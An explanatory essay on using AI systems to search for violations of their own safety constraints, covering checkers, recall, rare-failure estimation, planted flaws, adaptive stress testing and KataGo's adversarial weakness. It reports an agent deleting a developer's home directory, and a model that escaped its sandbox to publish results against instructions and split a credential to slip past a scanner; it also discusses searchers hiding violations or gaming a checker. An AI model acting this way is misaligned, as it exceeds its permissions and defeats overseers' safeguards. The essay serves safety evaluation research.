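# Using a capable AI system's own search to find violations of its safety constraints

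## What it means for a system to search for its own violations

Developers of AI systems set rules that a system must never break, then look for situations in which it breaks them. People used to do most of this searching by hand. AI systems now do a large share of it, and the searcher is often the system under examination or a copy of it. A developer can ask a model to criticise its own work, train one model to attack another, or have a model try to break out of the machine that holds it. All of these methods raise the question of how far anyone can rely on the result when an AI system did the searching.

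### A coding agent and one rule

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using tools. The most familiar kind is the coding agent. A programmer asks it to fix a bug or tidy a project, and it reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the output until it judges the work finished. Some of those commands can delete files, so suppose the agent's developer sets one rule: it must never delete a file outside the project's folder.

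That rule is a *safety constraint*, a stated condition that no trajectory may break. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run of the agent: the request, every file it opened, and every command it ran with its result. A *violation* is a trajectory that breaks the constraint.

The search covers whole trajectories rather than single commands because the same command can be harmless or ruinous depending on what came before it. "Delete the folder whose path is stored in this variable" is fine if an earlier step stored the path of a scratch folder, and a disaster if it stored the path of the user's home directory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the same point about models that work alone for hours or days, where each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

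The variable example comes from a real incident. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported on Sebastien Guillemot, a developer whose coding agents kept leaving junk in the computer's folder for temporary files. Guillemot asked Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic, for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clear it out afterwards. Fable wrote the script and then, unprompted, began an adversarial review of it, with a fresh copy of itself as the reviewer. Anthropic's software judged the job risky and handed it down to Claude Opus 5 and then to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the review's test passed, correctly classing the home directory as a place the script must not delete. Then a clean-up step, meant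 to remove the test's own leftovers, reused a variable that still held the path of the home directory and deleted 700 GB of files.

Smaller versions of this fault are common. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents thousands of routine tasks and counted how often they deleted a file without being asked. On tasks that involved moving, adding or removing files, two open-source agents running on 2025 models did so in 8% to 24% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. On tasks that only involved writing code, the rate was at or near zero. The deleted files were inside the project, so most of these runs would not break the rule above, but they give some idea of how readily an agent with ordinary instructions removes the wrong thing.

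Someone also has to settle what "outside" the project folder means before a search for violations can start. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which redirect one Windows folder to another. If an agent empties its project folder and the deletion follows a junction, files outside the project are lost even though the command names only a path inside it. That should surely count as a violation, but a rule written as a condition on the path in the command would allow it.

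### Searcher, target and checker

A search for violations involves three roles. The *searcher* looks for violations by inventing requests, arranging folders in awkward ways, or reading past runs for signs of trouble. The *target* is the system whose violations the searcher is looking for. The *checker*, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides whether a reported violation is real.

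The checker for the deletion rule can be a very short program that lists every file on the machine before and after the run and compares the two lists. Do and colleagues check for deletions in roughly this way, but they compare only the files of the original project, and only against the state at the end of the run. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a checker built the same way for the deletion rule would miss a wiped home directory, or a file that the agent deleted and then put back. Other rules can't be checked by comparing lists. To decide whether an agent changed its environment more than the task required, the same researchers have a language model read the logs and give a verdict, which can be wrong in ways that a comparison of file lists cannot.

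One model can do one, two or all three of these jobs. If the jobs are fully separate, an outside model might think up an awkward request, such as "free up some disk space" in a project folder that contains a link to the user's photographs. The coding agent then carries out the request on a throwaway machine, and the program compares the file lists.

The agent can also do the search itself. The developer shows the rule to one copy of the coding agent and asks it for a request that would lead it to break that rule. The developer then gives the request to a second copy and runs the same program to check what happened, so the agent chooses where to look but doesn't judge whether it broke the rule.

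A developer can also use one outside model as both searcher and checker. The model writes the requests, then reads the agent's log and judges whether the agent deleted anything it should not have. A misunderstanding of the rule can then affect both jobs, since a model that overlooked junctions when writing the requests will probably miss one in the log too. Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, Petri, separates the jobs by having an auditor agent converse with the target and a judge model score the transcripts.

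The target can also check itself. Someone else writes the requests, and after finishing, the coding agent states whether it stayed inside the project folder. Programmers rely on this arrangement every day without realizing it, whenever they accept an agent's closing summary unchecked.

Finally, the agent can do the whole check itself by rereading its plan or log, looking for deletions outside the folder, and reporting whether it found any. This takes few resources and needs no other equipment, but no part of the check is independent of the agent.

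The Guillemot case fits none of these neatly. The target was a script, the searcher was a model related to the one that wrote the script, and the checker was a path comparison that gave the right answer. But the deletion happened in the searcher's own trajectory, which nobody had made a target. A searcher that can run commands is also an agent, with the same power to do harm as the agent it examines.

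### Where the practice comes from

The idea is older than coding agents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, each with an incentive to expose flaws in what the other said. The paper compared this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is a good one, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score gives the answer. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) split the work into the three jobs described above: one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The question-writer and the chatbot were both Gopher, a DeepMind model,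 and the classifier was a smaller Gopher with extra training. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies to half a million machine-written questions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a single model both to summarise texts and to point out flaws in summaries, including its own. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided.

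By late 2026 this was routine work at OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had used automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that it had also used its strongest models to test the barriers around its own training systems. Anthropic had used auditing agents to examine Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before publicly describing them, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had built its own tests with an early version of Petri.

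### Why developers ask the system itself

The simplest reason to use the system's own search is that there are too many possible trajectories for people to check a meaningful fraction of them. An agent that chooses among only 20 commands at each of 50 steps has about 10^65 possible sequences of commands, not counting the different requests and folders it might start from. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a large effort for its time, collected 38,961 attacks written by people. Perez and colleagues generated more than ten times as many questions by giving a language model a one-line prompt that began a numbered list of things to ask someone.

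The same experiment also shows that a high failure count can be misleading, because a search can find many violations while covering few kinds of them. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke as much offence as possible, over 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had found one trick ("If you were invisible, what would you do?") and kept using it.

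Another reason is that a system may hold information about its own weaknesses that no outsider has. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both summaries and critiques, partly because they expected that if the part that writes summaries in some sense "knows about" a mistake, the part that writes critiques would too. A copy of a coding agent likewise interprets vague requests as the agent would, so it is well placed to guess which ones the agent will misread. The evidence is mixed. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own output, even though that output was harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to put faults into words was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. They concluded that even large models probably have relevant knowledge that never makes it into a critique, so a search may fail to bring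 out information the system has.

The last reason is that a searcher weaker than its target may fail to think of things the target could do. OpenAI saw something similar with a model it had built for long tasks. When the model met a restriction, it kept trying and found a weakness in its environment that earlier models had missed because they gave up. A search by one of those earlier models would presumably have missed it too. If the target is the most capable model a laboratory has, the only searcher of equal strength is the target or a copy of it. However, Perez and colleagues found that smaller models also wrote effective questions, so weak searchers can still find plenty of violations. But they may miss the violations that take the target's full ability to reach, which may well be the ones that matter most.

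Having a system search for its own violations raises two worries. The first is honest error. A coding agent that does not understand junctions will delete files through one, and its copy will never propose a junction as a test for the same reason. Perez and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in their own set-up, where biases learned from training data could limit both the question-writer and the classifier. The second worry is misconduct, since a capable model might find a violation and not report it, or treat a copy of itself leniently. The system is a promising searcher because it has similar abilities to the system being tested and reads requests in a similar way, but this similarity also makes its reports hard to trust.

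### Two meanings of "sound"

Whether the worry rules out using the search depends on what people want from it. A trustworthy search is usually called "sound", but that word covers two different things. In logic, a method of proof is sound if everything it proves is true. A search for violations can conclude either that it has found one or that none exist, and it can be trustworthy about one conclusion but worthless about the other.

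V is the set of all the target's violations, and R is the set of violations that the search reports. The search is sound in its *reports* if every reported violation is real, that is, if R is contained in V. It is sound in its *clearances* if a system that passes has no violations, that is, if V is empty whenever R is empty. Neither property implies the other. A search that never reports anything is sound in its reports, even though it clears systems that have violations. A search that flags every run is sound in its clearances because it never clears a system, even though some of its reports may be false.

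For the coding agent, the soundness of reports depends on the checker. If the program finds that a photograph outside the project folder existed before the run and is missing afterwards, and nothing else was running on the machine, then the agent deleted it. This is true whether the request came from a rival model, a copy of the agent or a person, and whatever their purpose. The more often the checker makes mistakes, the weaker this guarantee becomes. When a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise using its output only as a list of candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm.

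Soundness in clearances requires far more. The searcher must find the right request in a space like the one with 10^65 sequences, the target must behave in the test as it would in use, and the checker must notice what happened. If any of these steps fails, a violation goes undetected and the result looks clean, and Perez and colleagues state that their own method does not find every failure. Improving one kind of soundness can also weaken the other. To miss fewer harmful replies, Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the classifier labels a reply harmful, but they note that this produces more false alarms.

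## What a found violation proves, and what an empty search proves

A search for violations can end in a *witness*, a concrete input or trajectory that shows a violation and that anyone can replay. If the search stops without finding a violation, the outcome is a *null result*. A developer who distrusts the searcher can still rely on a witness by checking it, but a null result is only as reliable as the searcher that produced it.

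### Checking a witness

If a copy of the coding agent reports a request that makes the agent delete photographs outside the project folder, the developer can replay the request and compare the lists of files before and after, even if the copy's report is incomplete. In the same way, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if they came from a known liar.

A replay can fail to reproduce a real violation. An agent picks its words and commands partly at random, so a request that led to a deletion once may not do so again. OpenAI replayed some of its own incidents in 2026 and noted that the model might not repeat the same action, because of this randomness and because the rebuilt environment was imperfect. The log and disk state from the original run are therefore worth keeping. The test machine should record them, since a searcher that writes its own logs could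 invent a violation.

A witness also does not show how often the violation happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search optimising for bad behaviour can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. If the rule allows no exceptions, one witness is enough to show that the agent breaks it, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release will usually want to know the rate as well.

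### What remains after an empty search

A null result gives the developer nothing to replay, but its value can be calculated. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the target has a violation of some kind. Let r be the search's *recall*, the chance that it finds a violation of that kind if one exists. The search can come back empty because a violation exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or because there is no violation, which has probability 1 − p. (This assumes that the checker raises no false alarms.) The probability that a violation remains is the first of these as a share of the total:

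p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.5 and recall is 0.9, about 9% remains. If recall is 0.3, about 41% remains, so the search has hardly moved the developer from an even bet. With a recall of zero the formula gives back p. The starting probability matters a good deal too:

| Recall | Remaining if p = 0.1 | Remaining if p = 0.5 | Remaining if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
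| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Repeating a weak search may improve it little, because runs of the same searcher tend to miss the same things. If ten searches with a recall of 0.3 missed things independently of one another, they would all miss a given violation only about 3% of the time. But in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined each of 24 deliberately flawed medical models three times, and the three runs agreed in every case, so the second and third added nothing to the first.

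How much an empty search proves therefore depends on r, which in turn depends on what the searcher knows, how long it looks and whether it is trying. A searcher that deliberately holds back can push r towards zero without any outward sign.

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model describes a misleading null result. The company's existing evaluations had missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour, which it discovered only when staff began using the model internally under monitoring. In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public code repository. Its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked the submission, so the model spent an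 hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then published the result. In another case a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential in a command. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the command ran, so that the scanner never received the whole credential.

According to OpenAI, evaluations meant for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does. A test that stops after ten minutes has zero recall for a violation that takes an hour to reach, however many times anyone runs it. The same test might have been adequate for earlier models, which stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so recall measured on one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI caught these failures because, despite the clean evaluations, it had limited the model's use, monitored it, and kept the ability to pause access.

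### Random sampling and the rule of three

Developers rarely know what fraction of the violations a clever search finds. Random sampling is less clever, but it bounds the violation rate without relying on anyone's skill at guessing where violations lie. If each independent run breaks the rule with probability q, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume its risk was zero.

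If the coding agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows for about 1,000 violations in a million uses. Supporting a claim of 99.999% reliability at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 independent runs without a violation, which is expensive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce that expense.

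Published safety tests often use too few runs to rule out rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The paper's own example is a small model given extra training to compare secret passwords without leaking timing information. In 2,000 runs each, the models from before and after this training typically showed no failures, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

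The bound covers only the situations that the test sampled from. Suppose that no test folder contains a Windows junction, but one user's folder in 500 does, and the agent always deletes through it. The tests will never find a violation, but a million uses will produce 2,000, twice what the bound allowed. Even small differences between the tests and real use can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Users who do want to trick the model will search for the rare wording that works, which will make it more common in use than in the tests.

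Testing each request only once can also miss violations. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Several groups have tried to estimate how often violations occur without waiting to observe one. A request that fails to produce bad behaviour may still have some chance of producing it, which Jones and colleagues call its *elicitation probability*. They measure this probability for each request in a small test set. On a suitable scale, the highest values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to predict the highest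 elicitation probability in a much larger set.

When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for that prediction, the forecast was too low about a third of the time, which is the dangerous direction. They tested the method only where the large set came from the same source as the small one. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A small test set may contain no example of some rare kind of prompt, and a line fitted to the common kinds can't account for the missing kind. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which seems to work in small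 settings but changes the model being tested.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. They estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next word or word fragment, for cases where the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true rates by running each model about four billion times, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The more successful approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution g that makes the event common, and counts a hit on input x as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1, where f is the original distribution. A hit on an input that g makes a thousand times likelier counts as a thousandth of a hit, and this weighting makes the estimate correct on average.

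Importance sampling, however, still has to find an input that causes the event. If it finds none, it returns an estimate of zero, and the developer again has only a null result. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest events. Wu and Hilton's other approach needs no example of the event, because it fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates into the tail, but it was less accurate in their tests. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* nonetheless argues for such methods, on the grounds that nobody can search a large input space thoroughly enough to be confident that it contains no catastrophic input. Parulekar and Liu add that the best estimator depends on which mistake is worse. An older method that tends to overestimate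 did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, and a developer worried about catastrophe may well prefer that method.

More recent work applies importance sampling to the model's replies by sampling from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues push the model's internal activity in a harmful direction, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made, then either reweight the failures or extrapolate back from them. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly a thousand labelled runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's weights, and estimates rates down to one in a billion in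 models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

These methods work only if the less safe version fails in the same ways as the original. A reader's comment on a related method, described in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, gives an example. If the less safe version insults people by calling them "numbskull" and never "buffoon", the method will track the first word and miss the second, and could estimate the rate of insults at one in a million when the true rate is higher. Someone also has to define the failure in advance. These methods can estimate how often the agent deletes files outside its folder, but they won't find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has defined.

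### When the checker is wrong

A reported violation is trustworthy only if the checker is. If a search covers 10,000 harmless trajectories and the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will report about 10 violations, all false alarms. If the checker also flags one real violation, about one report in eleven will be real.

The problem gets worse if the searcher is rewarded for each confirmed report, as in many kinds of training. The 0.1% is an average over ordinary candidates, and the checker's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the operating system occasionally deletes old log files by itself, and the checker for the deletion rule attributes the deletion to the agent whenever this happens during a run. That might affect one ordinary run in a thousand. A searcher in training may discover that long tasks earn more confirmations and start to propose only tasks that run overnight.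 Nearly all of its reports are then false, even though nobody has tampered with the checker and the searcher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Training readily settles on whatever earns the reward, as it did when Perez and colleagues' question-writer kept returning to the word "invisible".

Very large searches need very accurate checkers for the same reason. Angell and colleagues used a judge model to decide which replies were harmful. With 10,000 replies to each request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would mark about 18% of the requests as having produced harm, even if no reply was harmful. The reported figure for Olmo-3-7B, one of the five models, was 17.9%. That finding could still be correct, but somebody would have to read the flagged replies to be sure. The 74% reported for Llama-3.1-8B is much too high for the same error rate to explain.

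An error rate of one in 50,000 would be very good for a judge model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to show odd habits and used another model to spot them. The judge flagged 0.02%, or one in 5,000, of the replies from models without the training. The researchers attributed this to flaws in the test prompts and in the judge. The second check that Perez and colleagues advise is practical as long as there are few reports.

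Checkers also miss real violations, which makes an empty search weaker evidence that none exist. If the searcher provokes an existing violation 90% of the time and the checker detects it 80% of the time, recall is 0.72. Starting from an even chance that a violation exists, an empty search then leaves a 22% chance that one remains, compared with 9% if the checker were perfect.

### Measuring recall with planted violations

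The obvious way to measure recall is to put a flaw into a target on purpose and see whether the searcher finds it. Because this *planted violation* is known in advance, the searcher's report can be checked against it. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with a collection of models trained to have hidden behaviours.

In the clinical study described above, researchers altered 24 medical prediction models, for instance by reversing the effect of a risk factor, and had a language model question each one without seeing inside it. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But the three runs on each model always agreed, so the study effectively had 24 results rather than 72, and its 95% interval for recall runs from 80% to 99%. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the search, an empty search would leave a chance of about 17% at 80% recall and 1% at 99% recall. The one flaw the language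 model missed was the smallest of the planted reversals, which suggests that recall would have been lower with subtler flaws.

Recall can also differ greatly between kinds of flaw. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested language models on climate-policy studies with planted errors. One model caught 86% to 91% of the flaws where the text made a bad argument but only 45% of those where an argument was missing, a difference that a single average would hide. The paper also tested several models on unflawed versions, and some raised far more false alarms than others. A searcher that flags everything has perfect recall, so measuring recall is of little use without also testing the searcher on unflawed cases.

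It is harder to know whether a searcher that finds planted flaws will also find natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared eight *fuzzers*, programs that look for bugs by feeding software many odd inputs, and found that they detected artificial bugs faster than natural ones. Planted flaws in language models can also be unrealistically easy to spot. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow set of examples. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), this leaves much stronger traces in the model's internal activity than ordinary training does, and an AI agent could use them to work out what the extra training was about.

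Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a habit matters. They used seven methods to train models to have the same harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, and matched the models for how often they showed the habit. One tool for reading internal activity identified the habit 41% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16% of the time in models that had picked it up from another model's replies. A developer who had tested the tool only on the first group would have trusted its null results far too much.

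Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that earlier researchers had trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had used one-word answers, and the models gave no reasons when an auditor asked them to explain a decision, which made the audit less successful. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed some of Szablewski's models, one tool worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. So recall on planted flaws can be too high or too low, and there is no standard correction. Most of this evidence concerns tools that look inside a model, and searchers that only watch behaviour may be affected differently.

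A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing on violations that arose naturally. OpenAI did this after its long-running model misbehaved. It rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions and ran the model in them again with a new monitor that followed the whole trajectory. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These violations were realistic, but people had already noticed all of them, so the exercise couldn't measure recall on kinds of violation nobody had noticed. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. This is another null result, and its value depends on how much the new monitoring would miss.

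## Turning an agent's planner against its own constraints

Some agents plan explicitly. They have a *world model*, which predicts the result of each possible action, and a search procedure, which tries out sequences of actions in the model before the agent commits to one. Go programs and many robots work this way. To look for violations, a developer can keep the model and the search procedure but change the goal.

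### Reversing the goal

Suppose a robot has to walk ten steps along a ledge, and its safety constraint is that it must never fall. It has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and any slip sends it over the edge.

The developer first fixes the robot's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, so that it behaves in the test as it would in use. The developer then gives the planner a new goal of reaching a state where the robot has fallen. The planner can no longer choose the robot's actions, so it chooses things like where the robot starts, whether the ledge is wet and when a foot slips. Finally, it ranks the falls it finds by how likely they are. Without the ranking, it might return only falls caused by freak events, such as an earthquake, from which the developer would learn little about the robot.

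In symbols, a trajectory τ passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the robot takes action aₜ in state sₜ. Its probability is

P(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where ∏ₜ means "multiply over all the steps". The first factor is the chance of starting in s₀, π is the policy, and the last factor is the world model's probability for what happens next. The planner looks for the τ with the highest P(τ) among those that end in E, the set of states that break the constraint. In practice it usually adds up the logarithms of the factors, which gives the same ranking and lets it score a trajectory one step at a time.

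The robot's most likely fall is a slip on the first step, with a probability of 1%. A fall on the second step has a probability of 0.99%, because the robot must first get through one step safely, and each later fall is slightly less likely again. The chance that it falls at some point is the sum of all ten probabilities, which is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The most likely violation can therefore be much rarer than violations as a whole, so a developer who wants the overall rate still has to estimate it by sampling.

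### Adaptive stress testing

Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford University developed this idea into a method called *adaptive stress testing*. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them how to avoid it. The searcher chose disturbances in a simulated encounter between aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the searcher doesn't need access to the simulator's inner workings. After each step, the simulator only has to return how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.

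The researchers chose the disturbances using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that have scored best so far. The search found several kinds of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also compared the prototype with TCAS, the older system, and became more confident that ACAS X would be safer. Their results formed part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which RTCA, an American aviation standards body, later accepted.

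The scoring has to balance finding a failure against finding a likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) sets out the standard version, in which the searcher loses points for unlikely disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the searcher also loses points in proportion to how far the run was from one. For two aircraft, this could be the distance by which they missed each other.

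Without such a measure of distance, a searcher rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. For the robot on the ledge, for example, the most likely trajectory is ten safe steps, with a probability of about 90%. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards are rare. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, it found failures that other learning methods could not, without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

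The "most likely failure" is also only the most likely one that the searcher found. When *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with a neural network trained by trial and error, the network found likelier failures in less time.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. The state is the conversation so far, the searcher's action is the next piece of text, and a failure is an unsafe continuation by the target. The main target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, before any safety training, and the searcher started as a copy of it. Starting from harmless Reddit conversations, the searcher wrote two continuations at each turn, the target responded to both, and training made the searcher more likely to write text like the continuation that scored better.

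The score had three parts. Two came from Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, which rated the target's text alone and then together with the searcher's. The third was the average log-probability the target assigned to the searcher's text, multiplied by an adjustable weight. This third part serves the same purpose as likelihood in the aircraft tests and keeps the searcher from producing gibberish. The trained searcher succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods, with text about twice as likely according to the target's probabilities. When Hardy and colleagues rewarded unsafe content alone, the searcher's text became less natural.

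These likelihoods are less informative than the ones for aircraft because they measure the probability the target assigns to a text, and real users may write quite differently. Llama Guard was used both to train the searcher and to grade it, so some of the measured success may come from the filter's mistakes.

### Learning from weaker agents

Sometimes failures are rare and all-or-nothing, so a search has no near misses to guide it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid robot that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester choosing starting positions at random would need more runs than the robot's training took.

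The same robot had fallen far more often earlier in its training, and the researchers used their existing records of that period to train a neural network to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting position. To test the finished robot, they drew a large batch of starting positions, ran the robot only from the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until it fell. This took 33 runs instead of 110,000 for a typical humanoid, and about 5 instead of 1,000 for a simulated car that had to drive without hitting a wall.

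The paper reports that the search needed 3,100 times fewer runs for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car. Because training the predictor also takes time, the overall speedup was smaller, at 61 times for the humanoid and 27 times for the car. At the humanoid's rate, a search that would have taken three days takes about an hour.

They could also estimate how often the robot fell, using importance sampling to concentrate on dangerous positions. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for plain random testing. This let them compare agents that random testing could not tell apart, such as the 36 of 50 humanoid versions that never fell in random tests.

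The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting positions that had led to falls in training. This often worked much better than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid, because the robot had learned to handle those positions and still fell from others. Their predictor can generalise to new positions, but it can't learn about a kind of failure the weaker agents never had. For example, records of OpenAI's earlier models would have contained no sandbox escape like the one by its long-running model.

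### How KataGo missed its own weakness

Go is well suited to planning because its rules specify exactly what each move does, so the world model is perfect. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a tree search explores the suggested moves and uses the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, which should expose many weaknesses, because when one side finds a flaw, the other loses and can learn from it.

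Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found weaknesses that this process had missed. They froze KataGo and trained a second program purely to beat it. Both programs used tree search, but they predicted their opponent's moves differently. KataGo used its own network to predict them, while the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and its own network only to choose its own moves. The adversary is therefore a reversed planner in the sense above, with KataGo's policy held fixed and KataGo's defeat as the goal.

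The first adversary used only 0.13% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a completely different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large group of stones that looped back on itself in a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack also worked on KataGo without the patch:

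| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

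KataGo's search failed here because it relied on inaccurate estimates of who was winning. The program was typically more than 99% confident of winning for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. A tree search can correct a bad estimate if it looks far enough ahead, but a bad estimate also directs the search away from the moves that would reveal the error. More search helped, as the table shows, but it took an enormous amount of computation. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, but learned to estimate who was winning from the results of real games against it.

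KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare in the program's self-play games, so it gets too little practice to learn them well. Two copies that misjudge rings in the same way are also unlikely to start attacking them.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation of the same attack.

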